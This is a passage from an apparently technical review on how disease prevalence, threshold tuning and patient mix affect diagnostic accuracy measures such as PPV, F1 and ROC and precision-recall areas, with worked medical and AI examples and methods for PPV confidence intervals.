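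A likelihood ratio above 1 means only that the condition is more likely after the test result than before it. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes it as meaning that the condition is more likely than not, which is wrong when prevalence is low. In the running example, the ratio is 4.5, but at a prevalence of 1% the probability of the condition after a positive result is 4.3%.

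The other stable measures combine sensitivity and specificity into a single number, which hides the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has the same diagnostic odds ratio, Youden's index and balanced accuracy as the one in the running example, but it misses twice as many cases and gives half as many false alarms.

Accuracy changes little in the table only because sensitivity and specificity are close in this example. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the share of people in each class, so with values of 90% and 80% it must fall between them. If both were 85%, it would not change with prevalence at all. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, accuracy would rise from 74.5% to 98.5% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy between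 samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

F1 falls furthest. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) traces this to one term in its denominator. Writing π for prevalence, one can rearrange F1 as

F1 = 2 × sensitivity / [1 + sensitivity + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) / π]

The last term is 0.2 at a prevalence of 50% and 19.8 at 1%. F1 also leaves out true negatives, so its value depends on which class the researchers call positive, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

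The Matthews correlation of a classifier that works depends on prevalence, despite the measure's reputation for coping well with rare conditions. Its square equals Youden's index multiplied by (PPV + NPV − 1), and predictive values change with prevalence. In the running example, the correlation drops from 0.70 to 0.17. The reputation has some basis, because the average score for random guessing doesn't depend on prevalence. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random guesses at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. Their average Matthews correlation stayed the same, while their F1 and area under the precision-recall curve rose with the share of positives.

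Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured such changes on 30 public medical image tasks. They tested neural networks on balanced data and again on subsets where one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. With the networks unadjusted, F1 differed between the balanced and imbalanced data by up to 0.46, the Matthews correlation by up to 0.32 and accuracy by up to 0.18. Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve remained stable. Like the resampling in RARE25, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not test step 3.

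### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity. A classifier that guesses at random has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its area under the precision-recall curve equals the prevalence. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that every precision-recall curve also ends at a PPV equal to the prevalence, because the threshold there is low enough to flag everyone.

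Many machine-learning researchers believe the precision-recall curve is better than the ROC curve when a condition is rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this belief to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated classifiers of varying quality on balanced and imbalanced data and found that the ROC curves did not change with the imbalance, which they took as a sign that ROC curves hide poor performance on rare positives.

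Their best argument is that the area under the ROC curve includes false positive rates too high to be useful in practice when prevalence is low. At a prevalence of 1%, a false positive rate of 10% produces 990 false positives among 10,000 people and at most 100 true positives, so the PPV cannot exceed about 9%. Few screening programmes would accept that, yet nine-tenths of the ROC plot lies at even higher false positive rates.

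McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed how the area under the ROC curve differs from the area under the precision-recall curve. Both can be calculated from the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at the score of each person with the condition in turn. The area under the ROC curve is one minus the average of these rates. The area under the precision-recall curve is one minus the product of (1 − prevalence) and the average of the same rates after each is divided by the share of all people who score above its threshold. Few people score above a high threshold, so dividing by their share makes false positives there count for more.

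Suppose six people, ranked from the highest score to the lowest, are healthy, ill, healthy, ill, healthy and healthy. The area under the ROC curve is 0.625, and the precision-recall area (calculated as average precision) is 0.50. Swapping the first and second people, or the third and fourth, corrects one ranking mistake and raises the ROC area to 0.75. The first swap also raises the precision-recall area to 0.75, but the second raises it only to 0.58. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every such correction raises the ROC area by the same amount, while corrections near the top raise the precision-recall area more.

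They think the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the condition is. The area under the precision-recall curve suits a chemist who can afford to test only the most promising molecules, because the chemist cares about the top of the list. In cancer screening, however, the worst outcome is a missed case. Missed cases have low scores, and improvement among low scores raises the area least.

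Choosing models by precision-recall area can also be unfair when the condition is much more common in one group of patients. That group will make up most of the highest-scoring patients, so the choice will favour models that improve predictions for that group. This happened clearly in simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect grew as the prevalences differed more. The theorem behind it assumes perfectly calibrated scores in the lower-prevalence group, so it suggests but does not prove the same effect in real models.

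The belief has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Richardson and colleagues reached a similar view from simulations. At the same point on the ROC curve, a simulated classifier had a PPV of 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives and 0.39 with one for every 99. Saito and Rehmsmeier would see a weakness that the ROC curve conceals, but Richardson and colleagues are right that this is one classifier at two prevalences, since each PPV can be calculated from the ROC coordinates and the prevalence. They also tried to remove prevalence from the precision-recall area by subtracting the score for guessing, by dividing by it, and by rescaling. None of these worked, because the effect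 of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

For readers who care mainly about the top of the list, they suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a certain false positive rate, such as 10%. This partial area still doesn't depend on prevalence. In their antibody example, a newer model beat a simple one by 0.07 on the partial area but by only 0.02 on the full area. Van Calster and colleagues dislike the partial area because the acceptable false positive rate depends on prevalence and sensitivity. But they agree on the main point, writing that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading".

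In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 17,018 patients in hospital with COVID-19 would need dialysis, and 9.5% of them did. Their model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 its PPV was 0.539 and its sensitivity only 0.372. They correctly conclude that the area alone is insufficient, and Van Calster and colleagues would agree. But low prevalence is a poor explanation for the low sensitivity and PPV. The figures imply a specificity of about 97%, so the threshold was very strict for a model of this quality. Reporting sensitivity and specificity at that threshold would have revealed the problem without a precision-recall curve.

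A measure's dependence on prevalence matters mainly when comparing results between datasets, rather than within one. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart-rhythm disorder, uses average precision to choose between models on the same data, where prevalence is the same for all of them. It warns against comparing that figure with results from data with a different prevalence. It also reports the area under the ROC curve.

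Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of model on each of four X-ray collections and tested them on the others. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell markedly. Both would fall if an X-ray finding were rarer in the new collection, even if the models worked equally well there, so these measures cannot show how much the models deteriorated. When researchers set the prevalence themselves, as in an enriched sample, the area under the precision-recall curve describes performance in an artificial population.

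### How a tuned threshold brings prevalence back in

Sensitivity and specificity are independent of the sample's prevalence only if the threshold is also independent of it. Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy or F1 on their data, and both measures depend on prevalence.

A classifier maximises accuracy by calling a score positive whenever most people with that score have the condition. In a half-and-half sample, these are the scores that are more common among people with the condition than among people without it. At a prevalence of 1%, a score must be more than 99 times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. The next table shows the effect on the classifier in the running example, again assuming normally distributed scores. The prevalence of the tuning sample varies, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

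| Threshold chosen to maximise | Sensitivity and specificity, tuned at 50% | Sensitivity and specificity, tuned at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% and 86% | 14% and 99.9% |
| F1 | 88% and 82% | 35% and 99.4% |
| Youden's index | 86% and 86% | 86% and 86% |

A reader who saw sensitivity and specificity of 86% and 86% in one study and 14% and 99.9% in another would probably think they came from different classifiers. The arithmetic of step 1 still holds within each study, but the sample's prevalence has influenced the results through the threshold. Choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's index avoids this, since the index doesn't depend on prevalence. However, the index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that the two are almost never equally important in medicine.

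A threshold can also depend on the sample's prevalence when nobody has tuned it. Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 that is meant as a probability, and users call anything above 0.5 positive. If the classifier was trained on a sample that was half positive, its scores are probabilities for people from that sample. To correct for a change in prevalence, Flores and colleagues multiply the odds of the score by the deployment prevalence odds and divide by the sample prevalence odds. In the running example, this divides the odds by 99, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8%, and a score of 0.5 to 1%. The correction works only if the scores were accurate probabilities in the sample.

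Few imaging researchers seem to adjust their classifiers for a change in prevalence. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that had used the same public datasets as they did. Only one mentioned recalibrating its scores, and about three-quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, probably because they used the default rule. In Godau and colleagues' own experiments, thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer the best once the prevalence changed.

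Threshold tuning can also create an apparent improvement where there is none. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a method that uses a language model's background knowledge to improve predictions on a new population. On diabetes data, where the disease was more common in the new population than in the training data, the method appeared to raise F1 by 0.089, with a confidence interval well above zero. However, the comparison used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the older method. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers tuned that threshold on the training data. The area under the ROC curve had shown no difference even before that tuning.

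Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before they test the classifier, for reasons unrelated to how many cases their sample contains. They often base it on how many false alarms doctors would accept for each case found, which is also the starting point for a measure called net benefit.

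## When sensitivity and specificity change between populations

A fixed threshold removes one way for prevalence to influence sensitivity and specificity. But both may still differ between the sample and deployment, because the makeup of the groups with and without the disease may differ. People with the disease range from those with hardly any to those with advanced disease, and people without it include both healthy people and people with an illness that closely resembles it.

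A spectrum effect is a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a change in these mixtures. Many papers call it "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "effect" in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, because tests perform differently in different groups even when nobody has made a mistake.

### How the mix of patients changes accuracy

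Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease. *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* (Leeflang, 2008) illustrates this with an exercise test for coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) in men with one of three kinds of chest pain.

| Type of chest pain | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite angina | 89% | 85% | 67% |
| Probable angina | 70% | 75% | 74% |
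| Pain not typical of heart disease | 22% | 54% | 76% |

Men with definite angina who have the disease tend to have severe disease, so the test detects a larger share of them. Suppose a doctor applies Bayes' theorem to the third group but uses the first group's sensitivity and specificity. The calculated PPV is 42%, close to the true 39%. The calculated NPV is 94%, but the true NPV is 85%. A man with a negative result would think he had a 1 in 17 chance of disease when it was really 1 in 7.

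Specificity depends on which other conditions the people without the disease have. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) discuss a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. The specificity was 76%, and leaving out those 72 patients would have raised it to about 82%. They made up 9% of the group but about 30% of its false positives. A study that used healthy volunteers as controls would have included no such patients.

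Sensitivity and specificity sometimes both fall as prevalence rises. Leeflang cites a study of dementia checklists in two groups of elderly people. In a screening group, where 41% had dementia, sensitivity was 78% and specificity was 88%. In a group already receiving diagnostic care, where 72% had dementia, sensitivity was 73% and specificity was 71%, probably because many of the people without dementia were impaired in other ways.

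Doctors also change the mix of patients when they decide whom to refer. Leeflang works through a hypothetical group of 100 women with breast cancer and 1,000 without. Ultrasound detects 82 of the cancers and clears 880 of the other women. If only women with a positive mammogram go on to ultrasound, 76 with cancer and 120 without remain, and prevalence rises from 9% to 39%. Ultrasound detects 62 of the 76 cancers, so its sensitivity is still 82%, but it clears only 90 of the 120 other women, so its specificity drops from 88% to 75%. The drop occurs because women without cancer who get a false alarm from one test are more likely to get one from the other. With the original specificity, Bayes' theorem would give a PPV of 81% among the referred women, but the true figure is 67%. An AI system tested on unselected patients could have the same problem if a hospital uses it only on scans that another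 test has flagged.

Referral can also remove the easiest cases. In one study of a protocol for diagnosing appendicitis, doctors excluded the children with the clearest signs and sent them straight to surgery. Prevalence was 36% and sensitivity 94%, compared with 59% and 99% in another study of such a protocol.

### How study methods change accuracy

The differences so far are real ones between groups of patients. Others appear only because of how researchers establish who has the disease.

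Under partial verification, people with a positive result are more likely to get the reference standard, and the study includes only those who get it. In the running example, 2,070 of the 10,000 people test positive and 7,930 test negative. If doctors verify all the positives but only a random tenth of the negatives, the study will contain 90 true positives, 1,980 false positives, about 1 false negative and 792 true negatives. The measured sensitivity will be 99% instead of 90%, and the measured specificity 29% instead of 80%.

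Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operated on children without that pain, so the sign had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 5%, which made it look useless.

AI research has the same weakness. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven of the 13 studies linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening. This leaves out cancers that everyone missed, so their sensitivities are probably too high.

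An imperfect reference standard can make accuracy seem to vary with prevalence even when the test and the disease stay the same. Leeflang's example is a blood test for clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The reference standard is a lung scan with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the scan correctly identifies 95 of them and wrongly labels 90 other patients as having one. The blood test is positive in about 90 of the 95 and 36 of the 90, so its apparent sensitivity is 126 out of 185, or 68%. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had a clot, its apparent sensitivity would be 90%.

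That calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of the scan's. If they tend to occur in the same patients, the test looks better than it is. Kohn and colleagues illustrate this with whooping cough. A genetic test detected ten of 27 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, detected eight. Five of those eight were positive on the genetic test, so a study that relied on culture would have reported a sensitivity of 63%.

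Finally, people who read images may adjust their judgement to how much disease they expect. Leeflang suggests that doctors who mostly examine women with symptoms will expect more cancer when they read screening mammograms, and will therefore miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. (Leeflang's thesis mistakenly calls this lower sensitivity and higher specificity.) Such expectations don't affect software with a fixed threshold, but they may affect a doctor who decides whether to act on its output.

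### A model of disease as a cut-off

Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller modelled what happens when a test measures such a scale with error, and Usher-Smith and colleagues later ran similar simulations. Each person has a true value of some trait and has the disease if that value is above the cut-off. The test result is the true value plus a random error, and it is positive if it is above the same cut-off.

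The numbers in this blood pressure example are invented. Suppose that hypertension means a true average systolic pressure above 140 mmHg, that true averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and that a single reading adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. In a specialist clinic the mean is 140, so half the patients have hypertension. In the general population the mean is about 114, and 10% have it.

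| | Clinic | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| Specificity | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 5.8 | 14 |
| PPV | 85% | 61% |
| PPV calculated from the clinic's sensitivity and specificity | 85% | 39% |

The cuff is equally accurate in both places, but the two populations differ in how many people are close enough to 140 for an error to put them on the wrong side. In the clinic, 38% of people with hypertension are within 10 mmHg of the cut-off, compared with 63% in the general population, where most hypertension is mild. The pattern is reversed among people without hypertension, with 38% within 10 mmHg in the clinic and only 13% in the general population.

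The PPV falls from 85% to 61%, not to 39%. In Brenner and Gefeller's model, too, PPV varies less with prevalence than the simple formula predicts, because specificity improves as the disease becomes rarer. According to *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), Brenner and Gefeller also found that sensitivity can depend on prevalence about as strongly as PPV does. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, likelihood ratios changed as much as tenfold.

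Whether the simple formula works here depends on why prevalence is 50%. Suppose researchers recruited equal numbers of people with and without hypertension from the general population. They would measure a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 94.5%, and the formula would give the correct PPV of 61%. The formula fails for the clinic because its patients' blood pressures differ from those of the general population, and the higher prevalence is only one result of that difference.

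### How much accuracy varies across published studies

In 2013, a team led by Leeflang looked for such changes in 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each on a different test. They left out case-control studies, whose prevalence is artificial. In eight of the 23 (35%), prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, the estimated change in sensitivity or specificity ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points.

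One of the largest changes was for CT scans that look for clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Suppose 30% of a doctor's patients have a clot. The likelihood ratio estimated for that prevalence is 18, so a patient with a positive scan has an 89% chance of a clot. A doctor who relied on a study with a prevalence of 57% would use a likelihood ratio of 6.2 and estimate the chance at 73%.

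Murad and colleagues repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, again without case-control studies. They sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into quartiles by prevalence. The odds of a positive test in people with the disease were 1.47 times as high in the highest quartile as in the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58), and the odds of a negative test in people without it were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). If the running example's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% came from a study in the highest quartile, these ratios would imply about 86% and 89% in the lowest. The blood pressure model changes both odds in the same directions, with ratios of 1.8 and 0.33.

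Both teams found that specificity falls as prevalence rises. Leeflang's team estimated that its log odds fall by 0.02 for each percentage point of prevalence, which over 40 points gives an odds ratio of 0.45. Murad and colleagues also found that sensitivity rises with prevalence, whereas Leeflang's team found no overall association. Murad and colleagues suspect that the earlier analysis was too small to detect one. That seems likely, since sensitivity rose with prevalence in the only two meta-analyses where Leeflang's team found a significant association. The two results suggest different explanations. Leeflang's team took theirs to mean that prevalence mostly tracks differences among people without the disease, while Murad and colleagues' result points to differences among people with the disease as well.

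Neither analysis shows that prevalence causes the change, and Leeflang's team explicitly denied claiming this. Both compare studies that differ in many other ways, and a change in prevalence alone can't alter sensitivity or specificity. Some third factor, such as severity or referral, presumably affects both prevalence and accuracy. Errors in the reference standard could also explain the change, because they made sensitivity appear to rise with prevalence in the lung clot example. Another possibility is that researchers in high-prevalence clinics use a lower threshold for calling a result positive, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Murad and colleagues found this pattern and list thresholds among the possible explanations, but they couldn't test this.

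Prevalence is still a useful warning sign. In seven of the meta-analyses with a significant association, Leeflang's team could compare it with other recorded features, such as care setting and referral pattern. Prevalence explained the variation in specificity better than any other single feature in six of the seven. A doctor choosing between studies can therefore reasonably favour one whose prevalence is close to the clinic's. Reviewers rarely help much with this choice, as only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews behind Murad and colleagues' data discussed spectrum effects.

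### Case-control designs and inflated accuracy

Case-control studies, which both analyses excluded, have their own spectrum problem because researchers often take the cases from patients with an established diagnosis and the controls from people who are plainly well. Leeflang describes a comparison of case-control and consecutive recruitment for an automated glaucoma test. With fairly severe cases and healthy volunteers, sensitivity was 64% and specificity 95%. Among consecutive patients with suspected glaucoma, they were 35% and 86%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.8 in the first study and 2.5 in the second.

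Lijmer and colleagues estimated the average size of this inflation from 184 studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reports their finding that case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. In the running example, that ratio is 36. If the true ratio were 12, and the error were split evenly between sensitivity and specificity, the true sensitivity would be 84% instead of 90% and the true specificity 70% instead of 80%.

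Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) checked this on 487 other studies and separated two kinds of case-control design. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times those of studies that recruited a clinical cohort, but only five studies had this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. For the other 37 case-control studies, the factor was 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). Both estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, but together they suggest that the bias comes more from which cases and controls researchers choose than from recruiting them separately. Recruiting patients non-consecutively inflated the ratio by a factor of 1.5. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence of an effect from case-control designs. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

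*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) provides some of the cleanest evidence for AI systems. It tested four models that score a chest X-ray by comparing it with written descriptions of tuberculosis and of its absence. Each model scored the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays against 800 from healthy people, and then against 800 from people with other illnesses. Prevalence was 20% both times, so only the controls changed.

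| Model | Area under the ROC curve, healthy controls | Area under the ROC curve, sick controls |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| OpenCLIP (not a medical model) | 0.602 | 0.527 |

MedSigLIP looks excellent in the first column but poor in the second, where CheXficient overtakes it. On a different collection of X-rays, its area was 0.918 against people with no abnormal finding and 0.331 against people with pneumonia, which means it usually gave a pneumonia patient a higher tuberculosis score than a tuberculosis patient. A clinic that tests people because they are coughing would see many patients with pneumonia.

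Akhtar and colleagues also set each model's threshold to give 95% sensitivity on one set of images and then applied it to four others. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of the 16 trials. Because sensitivity doesn't depend on the controls, differences in severity, equipment or labelling must have played a part.

The size of the change in sensitivity and specificity varies. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports sensitivity and specificity of 89% and 93% in selected groups of patients and 85% and 92% in unselected ones, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) found that case-control data gave results similar to those from a full cohort, provided that researchers collected the data strictly and reweighted them to a realistic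 ratio of cases to controls. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* reports a larger difference for AI that reads electrocardiograms for heart attacks, with pooled sensitivity of 92% in retrospective studies and 66% in prospective ones.

### Whether the sample's PPV is any better

Since sensitivity and specificity also change between populations, one might conclude that they are no better than PPV. To see what is wrong with this, extend the earlier formula to allow for a change in accuracy:

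sample PPV odds / true PPV odds = (sample prevalence odds / true prevalence odds) × (sample positive likelihood ratio / true positive likelihood ratio)

Readers who have a study's sensitivity and specificity can correct for a difference in prevalence by calculating the PPV with the deployment population's prevalence. The result will still include any error caused by differences in sensitivity and specificity between the two populations, but readers who have only the sample's PPV can't correct for either source of error.

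In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers test for bacterial infection in 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so the sample's PPV is 96%. A family doctor whose patients have a prevalence of 10% can correct this to 78%. In a study of the general population, however, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the true PPV for the doctor's patients 50%. The odds corresponding to the sample's PPV are therefore about 22 times too high. Correcting for prevalence reduces them by a factor of 6, but they are still 3.6 times too high.

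When the condition is rare in deployment, the first factor is usually far larger than the second. In the running example, correcting the prevalence lowers the PPV from 82% to 4.3%. If the study had also inflated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold, in the way described above, the true PPV would be 2.7%.

The objection is stronger when the two factors change the PPV in opposite directions. In the blood pressure model, the clinic's PPV of 85% is 24 points too high for the general population, and the corrected value of 39% is 22 points too low, so the correction hardly helps. Leeflang gives a real example, ultrasound for epididymitis (inflammation of a tube behind the testicle). In one group of patients, prevalence was 81%, the likelihood ratio 4 and the PPV 94%. In another, whose other diagnoses were easier to tell apart from epididymitis, prevalence was 39%, the likelihood ratio 16 and the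 PPV 91%. Using the first group's PPV for the second group would have been wrong by three points, while applying Bayes' theorem with the first group's likelihood ratio and the second group's prevalence would have predicted 72%, which is 19 points too low.

PPV can also be more reliable than sensitivity and specificity when only some results are verified. In the example where doctors verified every positive result and only a tenth of the negatives, sensitivity and specificity were badly wrong, but the PPV was still correct at 4.3% (90 of 2,070 positive results).

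In all of these cases, though, the prevalence came from patients who actually reached a clinic, so the mix of patients could change with it and offset some of the difference. In a case-control or enriched sample, the researchers choose the ratio, and the mix of patients doesn't change to compensate. If they choose healthy controls, the likelihood ratio is also too high, and the two errors multiply.

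## Calculating predictive values for a deployment population

Anyone who has a study's sensitivity and specificity can work out a PPV and an NPV for another population, given the prevalence there. Bayes' theorem does this in one line. Choosing the right inputs is harder, and so is working out how uncertain the answer is. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the deployment population, and decide what counts as one case: a person, a visit, an image or a conversation.
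2. Find the prevalence in that population, counted in the same unit.
3. Put the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity into Bayes' theorem.
4. Calculate an interval that allows for uncertainty in all three.
5. Repeat the calculation over the range of plausible prevalences, and publish the resulting curve.

The interval in step 4 covers only chance variation. If a spectrum effect makes the classifier less accurate in deployment than in the study, the true PPV may lie well outside the interval.

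### The population and the unit

Prevalence can differ greatly between groups of patients who take the same test. Lange and Brunner (2013), in *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials*, cite a classic analysis of electrocardiograms recorded during exercise. Patients with the same abnormality had a 93.8% chance of coronary artery disease in the highest-risk group and a 0.3% chance in the lowest-risk group. Lange and Brunner therefore recommend calculating predictive values separately for each risk group.

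Their own example is a CT scan of the heart arteries, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. They conclude that a negative scan is enough to stop investigating a patient whose pain is not typical of heart disease, and that a positive scan is enough to diagnose heart disease in a patient with typical angina. For patients in between, neither result is conclusive.

Lange and Brunner assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every risk group. That assumption is doubtful for heart disease, since the sensitivity of the exercise test in the previous section ranged from 54% to 85% across similar groups. Researchers who have enough patients should use each group's own sensitivity and specificity as well as its prevalence.

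The unit of analysis can affect predictive values as much as the choice of population does. In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) tested software that detects crackles and wheezes in recordings of children's breathing. Their data contain 19,693 sound events from 736 children. For single events, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 94%. When they instead called a child positive if the software flagged at least two of the child's events, sensitivity was 79% but specificity was only 78%, because a healthy child contributes many events and each could cause a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, they calculate a PPV of 58% for events and 29% for children.

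The prevalence also depends on whether events or children are counted. About 17% of the events were abnormal, but about a third of the children had at least one abnormal event. Combining the sensitivity and specificity for events with the prevalence for children would give a PPV of 87%, whereas using the figures for children throughout gives 64%.

### An interval for the PPV

*Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study* (Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau, 2005) gives a method that uses the natural logarithm of the PPV odds and needs only a calculator. Here it is applied to the running example, with 90 true positives among 100 people with the condition, 20 false positives among 100 people without it, and a prevalence of 1%.

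1. Calculate the PPV odds: 1/99 × 4.5 = 0.0455. The logarithm is −3.09.
2. Calculate the variance of that logarithm, which is (1 − sensitivity) / true positives + specificity / false positives. This gives 0.1/90 + 0.8/20 = 0.0411.
3. Take the square root to get the standard error, 0.203.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives −3.49 and −2.69.
5. Turn these back into odds (0.031 and 0.068) and then into probabilities.

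The PPV is 4.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 6.3%.

About 97% of the variance comes from the second term, so the precision of the PPV depends mainly on how many false positives the study contained. To estimate the PPV odds to within a factor of 1.5, researchers need about 23 false positives, which at 99% specificity requires testing about 2,300 people without the condition. A study with 100 cases and 100 non-cases would be far too small, even though it might measure sensitivity quite well. Gastwirth (1987), in *The Statistical Precision of Medical Screening Procedures*, came to a similar conclusion using data on lie detectors and HIV antibody tests. He advised measuring accuracy on moderately large samples before using a test where the condition is rare.

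Using log odds to calculate the interval keeps it between 0% and 100%. *Computing the confidence intervals for predictive values*, a guide to an R function for these calculations, includes an example of a test that is positive in 31 of 34 cases and negative in 32 of 44 non-cases. At a prevalence of 7%, the ordinary interval for the NPV runs from 98.1% to 100.1%, although an NPV can't exceed 100%. The interval based on log odds runs from 97.3% to 99.7%. The PPV is 20%, and its interval based on log odds runs from 13% to 29%.

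Mercaldo and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 simulated studies for each combination of accuracy, prevalence and sample size. The log-odds interval contained the true PPV 95.4% of the time on average, and the ordinary interval 93.3%. In the worst case, the upper end of the ordinary interval was above 100% in 47% of the simulated studies.

Their method fails if a study has no false positives, because step 2 then divides by zero. They tried adding about 1.9 to each cell of the two-by-two table so that the calculation always works, but the log-odds interval then contained the true PPV only 92.0% of the time.

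Simulation handles zeros more naturally. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, describes the usual method in an online calculator. If x of n people have some result, the uncertainty about the true proportion follows a Beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. For the running example, a computer draws a sensitivity from Beta(91, 11) and a specificity from Beta(81, 21), then calculates the PPV from them. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the PPVs.

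The calculations so far treat the 1% prevalence as exact, but prevalences are usually estimates too. Suppose the 1% came from finding six cases in a random sample of 600 people. The log odds of the PPV are the log odds of the prevalence plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so the two variances add. The variance of the log prevalence odds is 1/6 + 1/594 = 0.168, four times the variance from the accuracy study. The interval for the PPV widens from 3.0%–6.3% to 1.8%–10%. In the simulation, the computer would also draw a prevalence from Beta(7, 595) each time.

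Lange and Brunner ran simulations in which they estimated prevalence from 100 to 1,000 people. Intervals that treated this estimate as exact contained the true PPV only about 80% of the time, while those that allowed for its uncertainty did so 95.7% of the time.

### Where the prevalence comes from

For conditions that doctors diagnose and record, a registry or national surveillance programme may have a prevalence figure. Such figures usually leave out undiagnosed cases. They also usually describe the general population, so they suit a screening programme better than a clinic whose patients already have symptoms. For many AI systems there is no registry; for example, nobody keeps a national count of chatbot conversations that mention suicide.

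The alternative is to estimate prevalence by applying the reference standard to a random sample from the deployment population, as the study of the chatbot Ash did. It found six positives in 600 conversations, a prevalence of 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 2.2%). The estimate is rough, but it can be used for any classifier that might run on the same conversations.

If a classifier is already in use, its operators can estimate its PPV directly by applying the reference standard to a random sample of its positive results and calculating the share that are correct. This does not require estimates of prevalence, sensitivity or specificity.

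### Correcting the classifier's own positive rate

A cheaper idea is to run the classifier on the deployment population and count its positive results. The positive rate is not itself the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier in the running example flags 20.7% of people. But if sensitivity and specificity are known, one can work backwards. Write q for the positive rate, which is made up of true and false positives:

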